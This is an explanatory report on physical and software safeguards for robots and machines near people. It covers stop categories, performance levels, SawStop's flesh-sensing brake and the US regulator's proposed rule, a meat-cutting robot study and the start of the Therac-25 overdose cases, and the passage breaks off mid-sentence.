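# Physical safety stops and software safety policies for robots near people

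## Where a robot's safeguards sit and how they are judged

A robot that moves with enough force can injure a person in its way. Engineers guard against this in two broad ways, and a single robot may use both. They can fit a safeguard that works separately from the program that plans the robot's actions and cuts the robot's motion or energy when a sensor detects danger, much as some table saws stop the blade when it touches a finger. They can also make the planning program itself behave safely, through coded rules, training or written instructions.

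*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. He had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Keep-out zones, fences and sensors have since made factory robots much safer, but they help less with assistive robots, because a robot that feeds or dresses someone has to reach that person's body.

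### From a spoken request to a moving joint

Suppose a wheelchair user asks an arm mounted on the chair for a cup of tea. A planner, often a language model, breaks the request into steps: find the cup, grip it, bring it over. A learned policy, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and other sensor data into robot actions, works out the movements for each step and keeps updating them. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network turns the images and the request directly into motion. The motion controller treats the movements as targets, computes a smooth path for every joint, and sends commands to the motor drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. The brake is the last part of the chain. On many arms, a spring closes it when the power goes off, which holds the joint still.

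Designers can place a safeguard at any of these points. The planner can refuse a request or ask about it. Training can teach the policy to keep the cup level and slow down near a face. A safety filter between the policy and the motion controller can change or block commands that would violate a stated limit, such as a maximum speed.

External sensors act further down the chain. According to the manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop*, presence-sensing devices connect to dedicated safety inputs on the IRC5 robot controller, and a signal there stops the robot whatever its task program is doing. Such inputs have long been required. The 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, since replaced, required every robot to have at least one protective stop function for external devices, according to the OPC Foundation's *Overview*.

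Safe Torque Off, a function in the drive, stops the motor from producing torque. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* page explains that it does so without interrupting the supply voltage, which reduces the need for external switches and shortens the response time. The motor then coasts, and an outside force such as gravity can still move it, so a brake has to hold the arm up.

Safeguards at each position on the chain miss some hazards. A planner may have information that a brake lacks, such as whether the cup holds boiling water, but it can do nothing about a failed transistor in the drive.

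### Interlocks, policies and the code in both

A physical interlock, in the broad sense, is a safeguard that stops or blocks a hazardous motion using a sensor and circuit separate from the program that plans the task. Machinery standards use the word more narrowly. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical adoption of the basic machine safety standard ISO 12100:2010, defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous functions under specified conditions, "generally as long as a guard is not closed". It has a separate category, "sensitive protective equipment", for devices such as a light beam that stops a machine when someone breaks it.

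A software safety policy is a set of rules for safe behaviour, held in the same program that chooses the robot's actions. The rules may come from programmers' code, training, or a prompt.

Many interlocks run on code, so the contrast here is not between hardware and code. IFA (2017), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, includes worked examples of a safe stop for a drive under a programmable controller and of a paper-cutting guillotine with programmable logic. Both reach the upper levels of the reliability scale described below. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), better known as ISO 13849-1, covers safety-related parts with or without software, and allows them to be separate from the machine's control system or built into it.

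Trust in such a system depends on a narrow task, independence from the planner and evidence about how often it fails. Code that compares a measured speed with a limit has few branches, so engineers can review and test them all, which nobody can do for a large neural network that picks actions from camera images. Independence matters because one error should not make both the plan and its check fail. If a planner mistakes a forearm for a table edge and the safeguard relies on the same camera and network, the safeguard will probably make the same mistake.

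How independent a robot's safeguards need to be is still disputed. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for a safety system entirely separate from the AI that navigates. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, points out that existing safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. Both are opinion pieces. The standards require less separation than the EHS Today article recommends, since ISO 13849-1 allows a safety-related part to also perform ordinary operating functions.

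### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100 gives designers an order of preference. They should first remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine itself. For the tea-carrying arm, that might mean weaker motors, a lighter forearm, a lower top speed and a cup with a lid. If that isn't enough, they add guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices such as presence sensors. They use warnings, labels and instructions only for the risk that remains.

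ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, gives the reason for the order. Features inherent in a machine tend to stay effective. For example, an arm too weak to break a finger is still too weak when its sensor is dirty. But even well-designed safeguards can fail, users can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions.

Emergency stop buttons supplement this scheme. They work only if a person notices the danger and presses them, and the manual page *Robot stopping functions* warns against using them in place of safeguarding. A user with little hand movement may be unable to reach the button.

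Software safety policies have no obvious place in the order of safeguards. A rule in a planner's prompt may steer the robot away from danger, but it works only if the program follows it, much as a warning label works only if the user follows it. This suggests the rule belongs nearer the bottom of the order than the top.

The revision of ISO 12100 covers AI only briefly. The 2025 draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI" among the causes of hazardous machine behaviour. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, two drafts were voted down and a third came out for comment in August 2026, when the 2010 edition was still valid. IBF Solutions adds that anyone hoping for specific guidance on AI in the new text will be disappointed.

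### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses drive power at once. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* notes. A category 1 stop uses motor power to slow the arm along its path and cuts the power once the arm has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the arm comes to rest with the power still on and actively holds its position.

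Makers assign the categories to different events. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work beside people, uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or has a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 when an outside safeguard calls for a pause. Category 0 makes sense after a fault because the electronics that would control a gentler stop may have failed. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* page advises against category 0 unless unavoidable, because it wears the joint brakes, and the robot needs a restart afterwards.

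A robot stops in order to reach a safe state, in which a faulty machine no longer threatens anyone. An arm bolted to a bench is usually safe once it is still and unpowered. But a walking robot would fall over without power, and an arm that has pinned someone's hand would keep holding it there. Because of this second danger, the emergency stop on ABB's IRB 2600 arm disconnects all power except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, which let rescuers move the joints.

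Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, says that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance. The wording of ISO 12100 is changing in a similar direction. In the 2010 text, opening an interlocked guard while the machine runs triggers "a stop command", whereas in the third draft, which Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces in part, it triggers a command "to bring the machine to a safe state".

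### How rarely a safeguard may fail

Engineers judge reliability separately for each safety function, a single defined protective action such as "stop the arm when a person comes within one metre". The required reliability depends on a risk estimate based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. According to ISO 13849-1, such estimates vary because the criteria are subjective.

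The standard then grades the function from performance level (PL) a to PL e by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rates below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* page, which quotes the 2006 edition. The last column converts them into average intervals between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, every |
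|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Universal Robots reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified all its safety functions to PL d with a Category 3 architecture, a design in which no single fault disables the function. (These architecture categories are unrelated to the stop categories.)

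The intervals look long for one robot but less so for a fleet. Ten thousand robots at PL d, each working eight hours a day, would have between 3 and 29 dangerous failures a year in total. A dangerous failure means that the protection is missing, and someone is hurt only if they need it before a check or a repair restores it.

Engineers calculate the figure by adding the dangerous failure rates of every part in the chain from sensor to motor, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* page explains. If a sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 2 in 10 million per hour, a logic unit at 1 in 10 million and a drive cut-off at 3 in 10 million, the total is 6 in 10 million, which is PL d. A cheaper sensor that fails at 8 in 10 million would raise the total to 12 in 10 million and drop the function to PL c, even though the other parts are unchanged. Duplicate channels and self-tests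 lower the rate, and ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives a more exact way to calculate their effect.

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random. Software does neither, and a note in ISO 12100:2010 excludes software-only items from the definition of "failure". ISO 13849-1 therefore sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and test code. A learned policy fits neither approach well, because no parts catalogue lists its failure rate and nobody specified its behaviour line by line.

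Testing could in principle fill the gap, but it would take a great deal of operating time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to accumulate those hours. Retraining the policy would then put the result in doubt because it produces a different network.

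A further difficulty for home and care robots is that ISO 13849-1 is based mostly on experience with stationary factory machines, though it does not exclude other kinds. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that the key standards lag behind the technology.

### Five questions for any safeguard

Safeguards as different as a saw brake and a trained robot policy can be compared by asking what each one senses, how long it takes to react, what state it leaves the machine in, how its failures are estimated, and who can switch it off.

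A safeguard usually senses a proxy for danger. A light beam sensor detects that something opaque has crossed the beam, and a torque sensor detects resistance at a joint, but neither can distinguish a hand from a sleeve. A protective stop triggered when nobody is at risk is called a nuisance stop. An assistive robot that has to touch its user is especially prone to nuisance stops if its safeguard treats every contact as a collision.

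Reaction time runs from the first moment of danger until the hazardous motion has ended, so it includes the time taken by the sensor, the logic and the brakes. An arm moving at half a metre per second with a reaction time of 200 milliseconds can travel up to ten centimetres before it stops. That distance may be harmless in open space but far too long when the arm is working beside someone's eye.

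The state a robot stops in matters most when the person cannot move away from it. If a feeding robot stops with a spoon in someone's mouth, the controller logs a successful stop, but the person still needs help.

The kind of evidence behind a failure estimate matters, because a certified failure rate per hour, a success rate on a benchmark and a maker's assurance are not interchangeable. A policy that behaves safely in 99 per cent of test scenarios has no performance level, because that percentage cannot be converted into a failure rate per hour without knowing how often such scenarios occur.

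Workers have died after bypassing a robot's safeguards. Posch recounts how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 after he climbed over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. In 1984 an American die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap from the floor, bypassing its interlocked entrance, and the back end of the robot crushed him. Nuisance stops create all three of the usual incentives for going around a safeguard that ISO's 2025 draft lists: it slows the work, it is awkward to use, or it prevents a task altogether.

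The same draft also warns that people can defeat programmable safeguards through poorly restricted software access, and that a remote update can change the state of a protective measure. Software safety policies are even more vulnerable, because anyone who can edit a planner's prompt can delete a rule from it, and retraining can weaken a safe behavior without anyone deciding to remove it.

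## Saws that stop when they touch flesh

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a flat table. The operator pushes the wood into the blade by hand, so fingers pass close to the teeth in normal use. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics and a lifelong interest in woodworking, invented a way to detect when the blade touches a person. According to Automation World's *Sensors, Not Fingers, Stop Saw Blade*, nobody would license the technique, so he set up his own manufacturing operation in Wilsonville, Oregon. Saws that use it have been sold in the United States since 2004 under the name SawStop.

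SawStop's brake is a flesh-sensing stop, a physical interlock that fires when a human body touches or comes close to the dangerous part of a machine. It works the same way whether the operator is careful, tired or untrained. Its task is unusually easy because nobody wants the blade to touch skin and stopping the blade never makes matters worse.

### From a touch to a stopped blade

The sensor relies on capacitance, the amount of electric charge an object holds at a given voltage. The SawStop patent *Apparatus and method for detecting dangerous conditions in power equipment* (Gass, Fulmer and Jensen, 2007) gives the capacitance of a person touching metal with dry skin as about 25 to 200 picofarads. Larger people tend to have higher capacitance.

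Plastic parts insulate the blade from the rest of the saw. Two small metal plates sit close to the blade, or to the shaft that carries it, without touching it. A circuit feeds an alternating voltage to one plate. The signal crosses to the blade and then to the other plate, where another circuit measures its strength. When someone touches the blade, their body takes up part of the charge and the signal at the second plate drops.

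Dry skin conducts electricity poorly, so the saw may barely detect the lightest touch. Once a tooth breaks the skin, it reaches moist tissue, which conducts well. Operators should therefore expect a small cut even when the saw works correctly.

The inventors' early example circuit used a 200-kilohertz signal. Their later designs, which cope better with damp wood, use 500 kilohertz. Machine Design's *Capacitance System Stops Table Saws from Amputating Fingers* (2010) also gives 500 kilohertz.

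Either frequency is high enough for the circuit to detect contact with a single tooth. The rim of a ten-inch blade turning at 4,000 revolutions per minute moves at about 53 metres per second, so a tooth crosses a fingertip contact 6 millimetres wide in roughly 120 microseconds (millionths of a second). In that time a 500-kilohertz signal completes about 60 cycles, and a 200-kilohertz signal about 24. On a 36-tooth blade, the next tooth arrives about 300 microseconds later, and the signal recovers in between. A detector that averaged the signal over a longer period could miss the contact or react late.

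A finger typically lowers the signal by 15 to 30 per cent. The simplest detector fires the brake if the signal stays below a fixed threshold for 25 to 50 microseconds. Freshly cut wood can also fire the brake, because wood that is more than half water can lower the signal as much as a finger does.

To distinguish a finger from wet wood, the inventors looked at how abruptly the signal changes. In one of their later designs, a processor samples the signal every 6 microseconds and adds up the sizes of the last 16 changes, a window of 96 microseconds. A tooth entering and leaving a finger makes the signal fall and rise steeply, which produces a larger total than the gentler slope from wet wood. The inventors suggest starting with a threshold of about 30 per cent of the normal signal and adjusting it by experiment. Their own experiments used a hot dog in place of a finger.

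A hand that drifts slowly against the blade also produces a gentle slope, so that test could miss it. A separate check therefore compares the present signal with its lowest level several milliseconds earlier. Each added check detects another kind of contact but also makes wet wood more likely to set off the brake.

All this signal processing runs on a chip, so SawStop's interlock depends on code. But the code monitors only one electrical quantity, and engineers can test it by pushing a conductive probe into the blade thousands of times.

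In the brake, a spring pushes a block of metal or plastic, called a pawl, towards the blade's teeth, and a thin wire holds it a few millimetres away. When the detector senses contact, a surge of current melts the wire and the spring drives the pawl into the teeth. Gass and his co-inventors chose this arrangement because the solenoids in earlier saw brakes were too slow.

*Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, Cox's guide to one model, describes an aluminium brake that stops the blade in less than 5 milliseconds. The blade's momentum then carries it below the table, and the saw cuts power to the motor. Most of those 5 milliseconds are spent moving the metal parts. In an early version of the design, the electronics needed about 50 microseconds to detect contact and at most another 100 to release the brake pawl, which then took one to three milliseconds to reach the blade.

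SawStop describes the sequence as detect, stop, drop and reset. Resetting means fitting a new brake cartridge and usually a new blade. Until then the saw can't be used, but it is in a good safe state because the blade is still, out of reach and without power, and the operator can move away.

### How deep the cut goes

A hand keeps moving while the blade is stopping. Multiplying the hand's speed by the stopping time gives a simple estimate of how far the hand travels into the blade's path.

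| Speed of the hand | Travel in 5 milliseconds | Travel in 50 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 metres per second | 1.8 mm | 18 mm |
| 1 metre per second | 5 mm | 50 mm |
| 2 metres per second | 10 mm | 100 mm |

The right-hand column shows why earlier brakes did not solve the problem. Gass and colleagues estimated that the electromagnetic brakes in an older bandsaw design would take between 50 milliseconds and one second to stop the blade. At 1 metre per second, even 50 milliseconds is long enough to lose a finger.

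Real cuts from a SawStop are shallower than the table suggests, because the blade slows and drops away before the 5 milliseconds are up. The best public measurements are in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule from the US agency that regulates household products. The agency's staff drove a conductive rubber probe into spinning blades at 1 metre per second. A circuit attached to the probe imitated the electrical properties of a human body. Over 11 runs, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into the probe. A rival saw from Bosch, the REAXX, cut between 1.8 and 2.5 millimetres.

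The Commission proposed a limit of 3.5 millimetres at that speed. It derived the limit from the work of UL, an American standards and testing organisation, which had placed the boundary between simple and complex finger wounds at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin. Simple cuts usually heal without complications, while deeper ones can damage nerves and arteries and need surgery. The staff subtracted half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin because the probe represents the flesh beneath it.

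The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, wanted tests at higher hand speeds too, because faster-moving hands suffer worse injuries. The Consumer Product Safety Commission replied that one test speed is enough because the depth of the cut increases linearly with speed. It also cited evidence that hands are unlikely to approach the blade faster than 0.37 metres per second.

That last figure came from Gass, who had a commercial interest in the rule. The Commission's study of injuries in 2017 partly supports it. In about 57 per cent of cases the blade had not pulled the victim's hand in, which suggests the hand approached more slowly, but some of the other approaches could have been much faster. The Commission accepted that above 1 metre per second the brake may not prevent an injury that needs surgery. The brake might still turn an amputation into a wound that a surgeon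 can repair.

The proposal set a limit on the injury and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. SawStop jams the blade, whereas the REAXX used a small explosive charge to pull it down. The Felder Group's system detects a hand before contact using an electric field around the blade. It then reverses the polarity of an electromagnet so that two magnets repel each other and push the blade below the table. Felder offers this only on a saw that costs more than $25,000.

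### Thirty thousand injuries a year

The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that American emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 injuries from table saw blades in almost every year from 2010 to 2021. For 2017, its staff did a special study to collect details of individual accidents that the routine statistics leave out. They estimated 26,500 emergency visits, about 96 per cent of them for injured fingers. Some 16,100 people had lacerations, 5,500 had fractures and 2,800 had amputations. The staff used a statistical model to estimate about 22,700 more injuries treated elsewhere, mostly in doctors' offices, for a total of 49,176.

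Amputations made up about 9 per cent of that total but 55 per cent of its estimated cost. A brake that turned every amputation into a shallow cut would therefore remove more than half the cost, even if it prevented no accidents.

Saw makers argued that better guards were already solving the problem. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required a modular blade guard, a removable set of barriers around the blade. The guard attaches to a riving knife, a curved plate that keeps the two halves of the cut wood from closing on the blade. The 2017 study seemed to support the makers' argument, estimating that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the new standard than on saws that did.

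The Commission, however, found no statistically significant fall in yearly injuries, amputations or hospital admissions between 2010 and 2021, even though saws with modular guards came to make up most of those in use. It also found no significant trend in the rate of injury per saw.

One possible explanation is that cautious people were more likely to buy the new saws. They would have had fewer accidents on any saw, so the new models would look safer even if they prevented no injuries. The special study also covered only one year, and the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of cases. The Commission gave more weight to the long-term figures, which seems right, although those figures do not account for changes in how much people used their saws.

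The brake's effectiveness in everyday use is harder to establish than its performance in a test. SawStop told the Commission that more than 7,000 activations had resulted in no severe injuries. This is strong evidence about what happens when the brake fires, but much weaker evidence about how often it fails to fire, because a count of activations leaves out any saw that didn't react. The figure also doesn't establish a performance level for the brake.

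The Commission assumed that the brake would remove 90 per cent of the cost of blade injuries. It allowed for hands that move too fast, operators who switch the system off, people who take more risks because they feel protected, and cuts from the blade while the saw is not running. In a survey covering 2007 and 2008, the motor was off in 5.5 per cent of table saw injuries.

### The argument over requiring a brake

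Gass and several colleagues petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory standard in April 2003. The Commission opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and issued a revised version in November 2023. It estimated that the revised rule would cost $208 million to $401 million a year and yield a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

Those net figures are somewhat too high on the Commission's own assumptions. They include the full cost of blade injuries as savings, but the Commission assumed elsewhere that the brake would prevent 90 per cent of that cost. Using 90 per cent lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still a large net benefit.

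The result depends more heavily on the value placed on pain. Pain and suffering make up about 69 per cent of the estimated injury cost, and the Commission's model values them using jury awards. The total benefit is about $3,500 over the life of a bench saw, the light, portable kind that makes up most sales. If medical bills and lost work account for the same share of injury costs on bench saws as on all saws, they make up only about $1,100 of that benefit. The rule would cost between $338 and $1,210 per bench saw, so at the high end, savings on medical bills and lost work alone would not cover the cost.

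The brake's benefit also depends on how well modular guards work, which is disputed. If the guards cut the risk sevenfold, new saws already prevent many of the injuries the brake would. On that assumption, the Commission concluded only that the net benefit "would not be strongly negative and could be positive".

Price was the most common objection. Bench saws started at about $130 to $140, while SawStop's cheapest model cost $900. The Commission expected the least expensive saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and annual sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. Opponents warned that people would keep old saws or cut wood with more dangerous tools. The Commission accepted that some might, but said the benefits would still be well above the costs even if the rule were only 70 per cent effective.

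Patents made the price problem worse. SawStop had already used two of them to drive out a competitor when the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its REAXX saw in January 2017. Critics, including the federal government's advocate for small businesses, said that requiring a brake would give SawStop a monopoly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission answered that two of SawStop's patents had expired, that Felder had developed a different system and that manufacturers would have three years to comply. These are reasons to expect competition eventually, but they did not guarantee a cheap licence when the rule took effect, and the Commission has no power to license patents or control prices.

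The Commission conceded that some small manufacturers would probably leave the market, since a firm unable to get a licence would have to invent its own system or stop making table saws. The Power Tool Institute estimated that redesign would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million, while Gass said that SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw.

Each activation also costs the owner a brake cartridge, at about $95, and a blade, at $30 to $90. SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that a saw's brake fires about once in nine years of use, and the Commission calculated an average cost of $14 a year. The Power Tool Institute thought $36 more likely. Either average is small compared with the price of the saw, but the owner pays the full replacement cost at once, even after a false alarm. Bosch's design was cheaper to reset because it did not destroy the blade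 and its $100 cartridge could be used twice.

The staff tested some of the technical objections. Bosch warned that the brake might not work on building sites without a properly grounded outlet, so the staff disconnected the ground and found no effect. Others doubted that a light saw could survive the shock, so the staff fitted a SawStop cartridge to a 33-pound battery-powered saw and fired it with the blade at full speed. The saw jumped about an inch and was not damaged, although this test did not include a working contact sensor.

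Many woodworkers objected on principle. Of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal, only about 66 supported regulation. Some opponents owned a SawStop but thought buyers should decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Others feared that people who trusted the brake would become careless, including with tools that had no brake. The Commission said it could not predict whether this would happen. It argued that people would still avoid a spinning blade, and that an effective brake would make injuries less severe even if the number of accidents rose.

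The Commission never adopted the rule, so buyers can still choose whether to pay for the brake. It withdrew the proposal in a Federal Register notice as of 29 September 2025, along with proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. The only reason it gave was that it no longer intended to issue final rules on these subjects. The Commission did not revise its estimates of injuries or benefits, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

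### Guards that come off and brakes that switch off

Table saw accidents offer unusually direct evidence of how often people remove safeguards. The Power Tool Institute analysed 299 accidents between 2007 and 2015. About 35 per cent involved saws that had come with a modular guard, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off before the accident. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also found in 2017 that most injuries happened on saws with no guard in place. Among the people hurt, owners of modular guards had apparently removed them as often as owners of older guards.

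These figures cover only injured people. Someone who removes a guard is more likely to be hurt, so the share of all operators who work without one is probably lower. The figures still undermine a safety case that assumes the guard will be in place.

Operators mostly removed the guard for practical reasons. They wanted to see the blade or make a cut that the guard obstructs, and some cuts are impossible with a guard on. Removing it may be sensible for one job, but if putting it back takes time and the next cut works just as well without it, the operator may leave it off.

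SawStop's brake avoids most of this, because it does nothing until someone touches the blade. The Commission therefore expected most owners to have little reason to bypass it. Wet wood is the main exception, along with aluminium and other conductive materials. Cutting them can trigger the brake with no hand nearby, and this nuisance stop also ruins the cartridge.

SawStop saws have a bypass mode that the operator can select before cutting such material. The brake turns back on the next time the saw starts, so an operator who wants to keep working without it must select the bypass again for every start. A removed guard, by contrast, stays off until someone refits it. Operators can still use the bypass unnecessarily, and the Commission acknowledged that some owners might.

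The same idea could suit an assistive robot. Suppose a carer has to switch off a contact sensor so that an arm can help a person out of a coat. The sensor would come back on automatically when the task ends, because a carer who had to re-enable it through a menu might forget and leave the person unprotected for weeks.

### When the workpiece is flesh too

SawStop's method works only if the workpiece differs electrically from a hand. Dry wood does, damp wood differs less, and raw meat hardly differs at all, so a brake triggered by moist tissue would fire on every cut in a meat plant.

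Designers of meat-processing machinery have worked around this by identifying the operator in another way. Gass and colleagues describe earlier skinning machines whose operators wore gloves with a fine wire mesh inside. When the mesh touched a metal part in the dangerous area, it completed a circuit, and the machine cut power to its motor, reversed the motor or released a clutch. These systems were slower than SawStop's, but the machines also ran slowly, so they did not need to stop as fast.

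BladeStop, a bandsaw for meat plants, also senses the operator's body through a strap, which lets it distinguish the person from the meat. An additional camera system, GloveCheck, detects gloves.

Both methods depend on something the operator wears. The strap must be on and make good electrical contact. A camera that detects gloves can trigger a stop before the blade touches anyone, which a contact sensor cannot, but it may miss a bare hand or a glove covered in blood and fat. SawStop requires no worn equipment, so it protects a visitor who leans on the table as well as it protects the owner, while a visitor to a meat plant would first need the right equipment.

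The problem is harder for assistive robots. Having a person wear a strap would not help a robot that washes their face, because the robot can already identify them. It has to distinguish a gentle wipe from a harmful push, which is one reason engineers of collaborative arms limit contact force instead of forbidding contact.

### A robot with a carving knife

Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech tried to protect people from a general-purpose robot that cuts meat. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, they mounted an electric carving knife on a UR10, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. A worker places the meat in front of the robot and may reach in again to reposition it. The robot photographs the meat, plans a cut and shows the plan on a screen, where the worker can approve it or drag the cutting line to a better place.

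A webcam above the arm watches for hands. Google's MediaPipe software locates 21 points on each hand it finds. If any point falls inside a zone around the robot's work area, the program sets the arm's speed to zero. A strip of lights turns red, and the arm stays still until the hand has left. The lights turn yellow when a hand is nearby but beyond the robot's reach.

The knife has its own force sensor, in the mount, that measures how hard the knife presses against whatever it is cutting. The researchers measured the highest force during normal cuts and set a threshold somewhat above it. If the blade hits bone, a fixture or the table, the force exceeds the threshold and the robot stops.

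The knife works almost in reverse to SawStop, reacting when it meets something hard, whereas the saw's brake fires when the blade meets soft, moist tissue. A finger would resist the knife much as pork does until the blade reached bone, by which time the injury would be serious. The researchers say they designed the knife to protect the equipment and avoid unwanted objects. The system relies mainly on the camera to protect people.

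They tested the parts separately before showing the whole system. In the camera test, five volunteers each reached into the work area ten times while the robot followed a planned path, with no knife fitted and no real meat. The system detected the hand in 47 of 50 trials and raised no false alarms. The paper reports 96 per cent accuracy, although 47 out of 50 is 94 per cent.

The camera missed three hands in 50 trials, too few misses to give a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. Even the measured 6 per cent is far too high for a safety function. If a worker reached in ten times an hour, the camera would miss a hand about once every 100 minutes. The arm's built-in safety functions, at performance level d, should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

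The reported stopping time, an average of 9.5 milliseconds, is measured from when the program detected a hand, so it leaves out the time between the hand's arrival and its detection. This makes it less close to SawStop's performance than it sounds. The monitoring program runs 60 times a second, which alone can add up to 17 milliseconds, enough for a hand moving at 1 metre per second to cover 17 millimetres. The reported time is also so short for an industrial arm that it may mark when the arm received the command to stop, before it had come to rest.

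The blades of an electric carving knife keep moving after the robot arm halts, so a worker who reached towards the paused robot could still touch a running blade. The researchers list switching the knife off when a person is present as a possible improvement.

In the knife tests, the robot cut towards 3D-printed bones hidden in its path. It detected the contact in all 20 trials but took an average of 2.1 seconds to stop, and more than 4 seconds in three trials. The researchers attribute the delay to the knife sliding along the bone before the force built up, and suggest adjusting the threshold. An arm moving at 5 centimetres per second would travel about 10 centimetres in that time. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more unnecessary stops in tough meat.

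The system is also less independent than a saw brake. The same small computer plans the cuts, commands the arm and runs the hand detector. The knife's sensor has its own microcontroller, but it sends its stop signal to that computer over Bluetooth. If the computer froze, both safeguards could fail. The hand detector is therefore closer to a safety filter than to a physical interlock. Wiring a stop signal into the arm's dedicated safety inputs would reduce this dependence, but the camera software would still miss some hands.

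After these tests, Parekh and colleagues demonstrated the complete robot to 20 experts, ten from meat processing and ten from robotics. The experts watched it slice a pork loin, once with only a manual emergency stop button and once with the camera and the force-sensing knife. They then watched it trim fat from pork chops with and without the screen that shows its plans. After each demonstration they rated the robot from 1 to 7 for safety, usefulness and how little supervision it seemed to need.

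The experts rated the versions with the new features higher, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop to the button. Their general concern about safety fell slightly after the demonstrations, but the change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

The comparison with a manual button makes the automatic system look better than it should. The researchers describe the button as standard industrial practice, but it is only meant to supplement other safeguards. A light curtain or laser scanner wired to the arm's safety inputs would have been a fairer comparison. Such a device would stop the robot whenever anything entered the area, but it would also cause more interruptions for a worker who has to keep reaching in.

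The ratings also measure how safe the robot looked, which can differ considerably from how safe it is. No one counted missed hands or timed the stops during the demonstrations. At the 6 per cent miss rate from the earlier trials, a demonstration in which someone reached in three times would have an 83 per cent chance of having no misses.

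## Therac-25: a machine whose hardware interlocks were replaced by software

The meat-cutting robot used one computer both to plan its cuts and to detect hands. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, likewise relied on one computer to run each treatment and to check that it was safe. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, three of them fatal.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25, and eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada used it. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits, official files and letters, and had to infer much of what they wrote about AECL's management and software development.

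### Two beams and one turntable

The machine accelerates electrons into a narrow beam that is dangerous if it reaches a patient directly. In electron mode, for tumours near the surface, magnets sweep the beam to spread it out. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target that gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener makes the X-rays even. The flattener absorbs so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the investigation.

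A turntable rotates the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. Its third position holds a mirror and is for using a light to line up the patient while the beam is off. The basic danger is that the machine could fire the beam at the X-ray current while the target and flattener are out of its path. The computer reads the turntable's position from three small switches.

The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same two modes. AECL and a French partner, CGR, had made it by adding a computer to an older machine that could run without one. They kept the older machine's protection, including mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all this hardware. The new machine could still cut its power after a hardware fault, but software now checked that the turntable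 was in the right place.

A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, reusing routines from earlier Therac machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number.

### An edit made too quickly

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered the treatment data for a man who needed electron therapy on his back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She was back at the bottom of the screen within eight seconds.

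The program ran several tasks at once, and they passed information to each other through shared variables. This left it open to race conditions, errors that depend on the exact order in which tasks read and change the same data. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened from AECL's own description:

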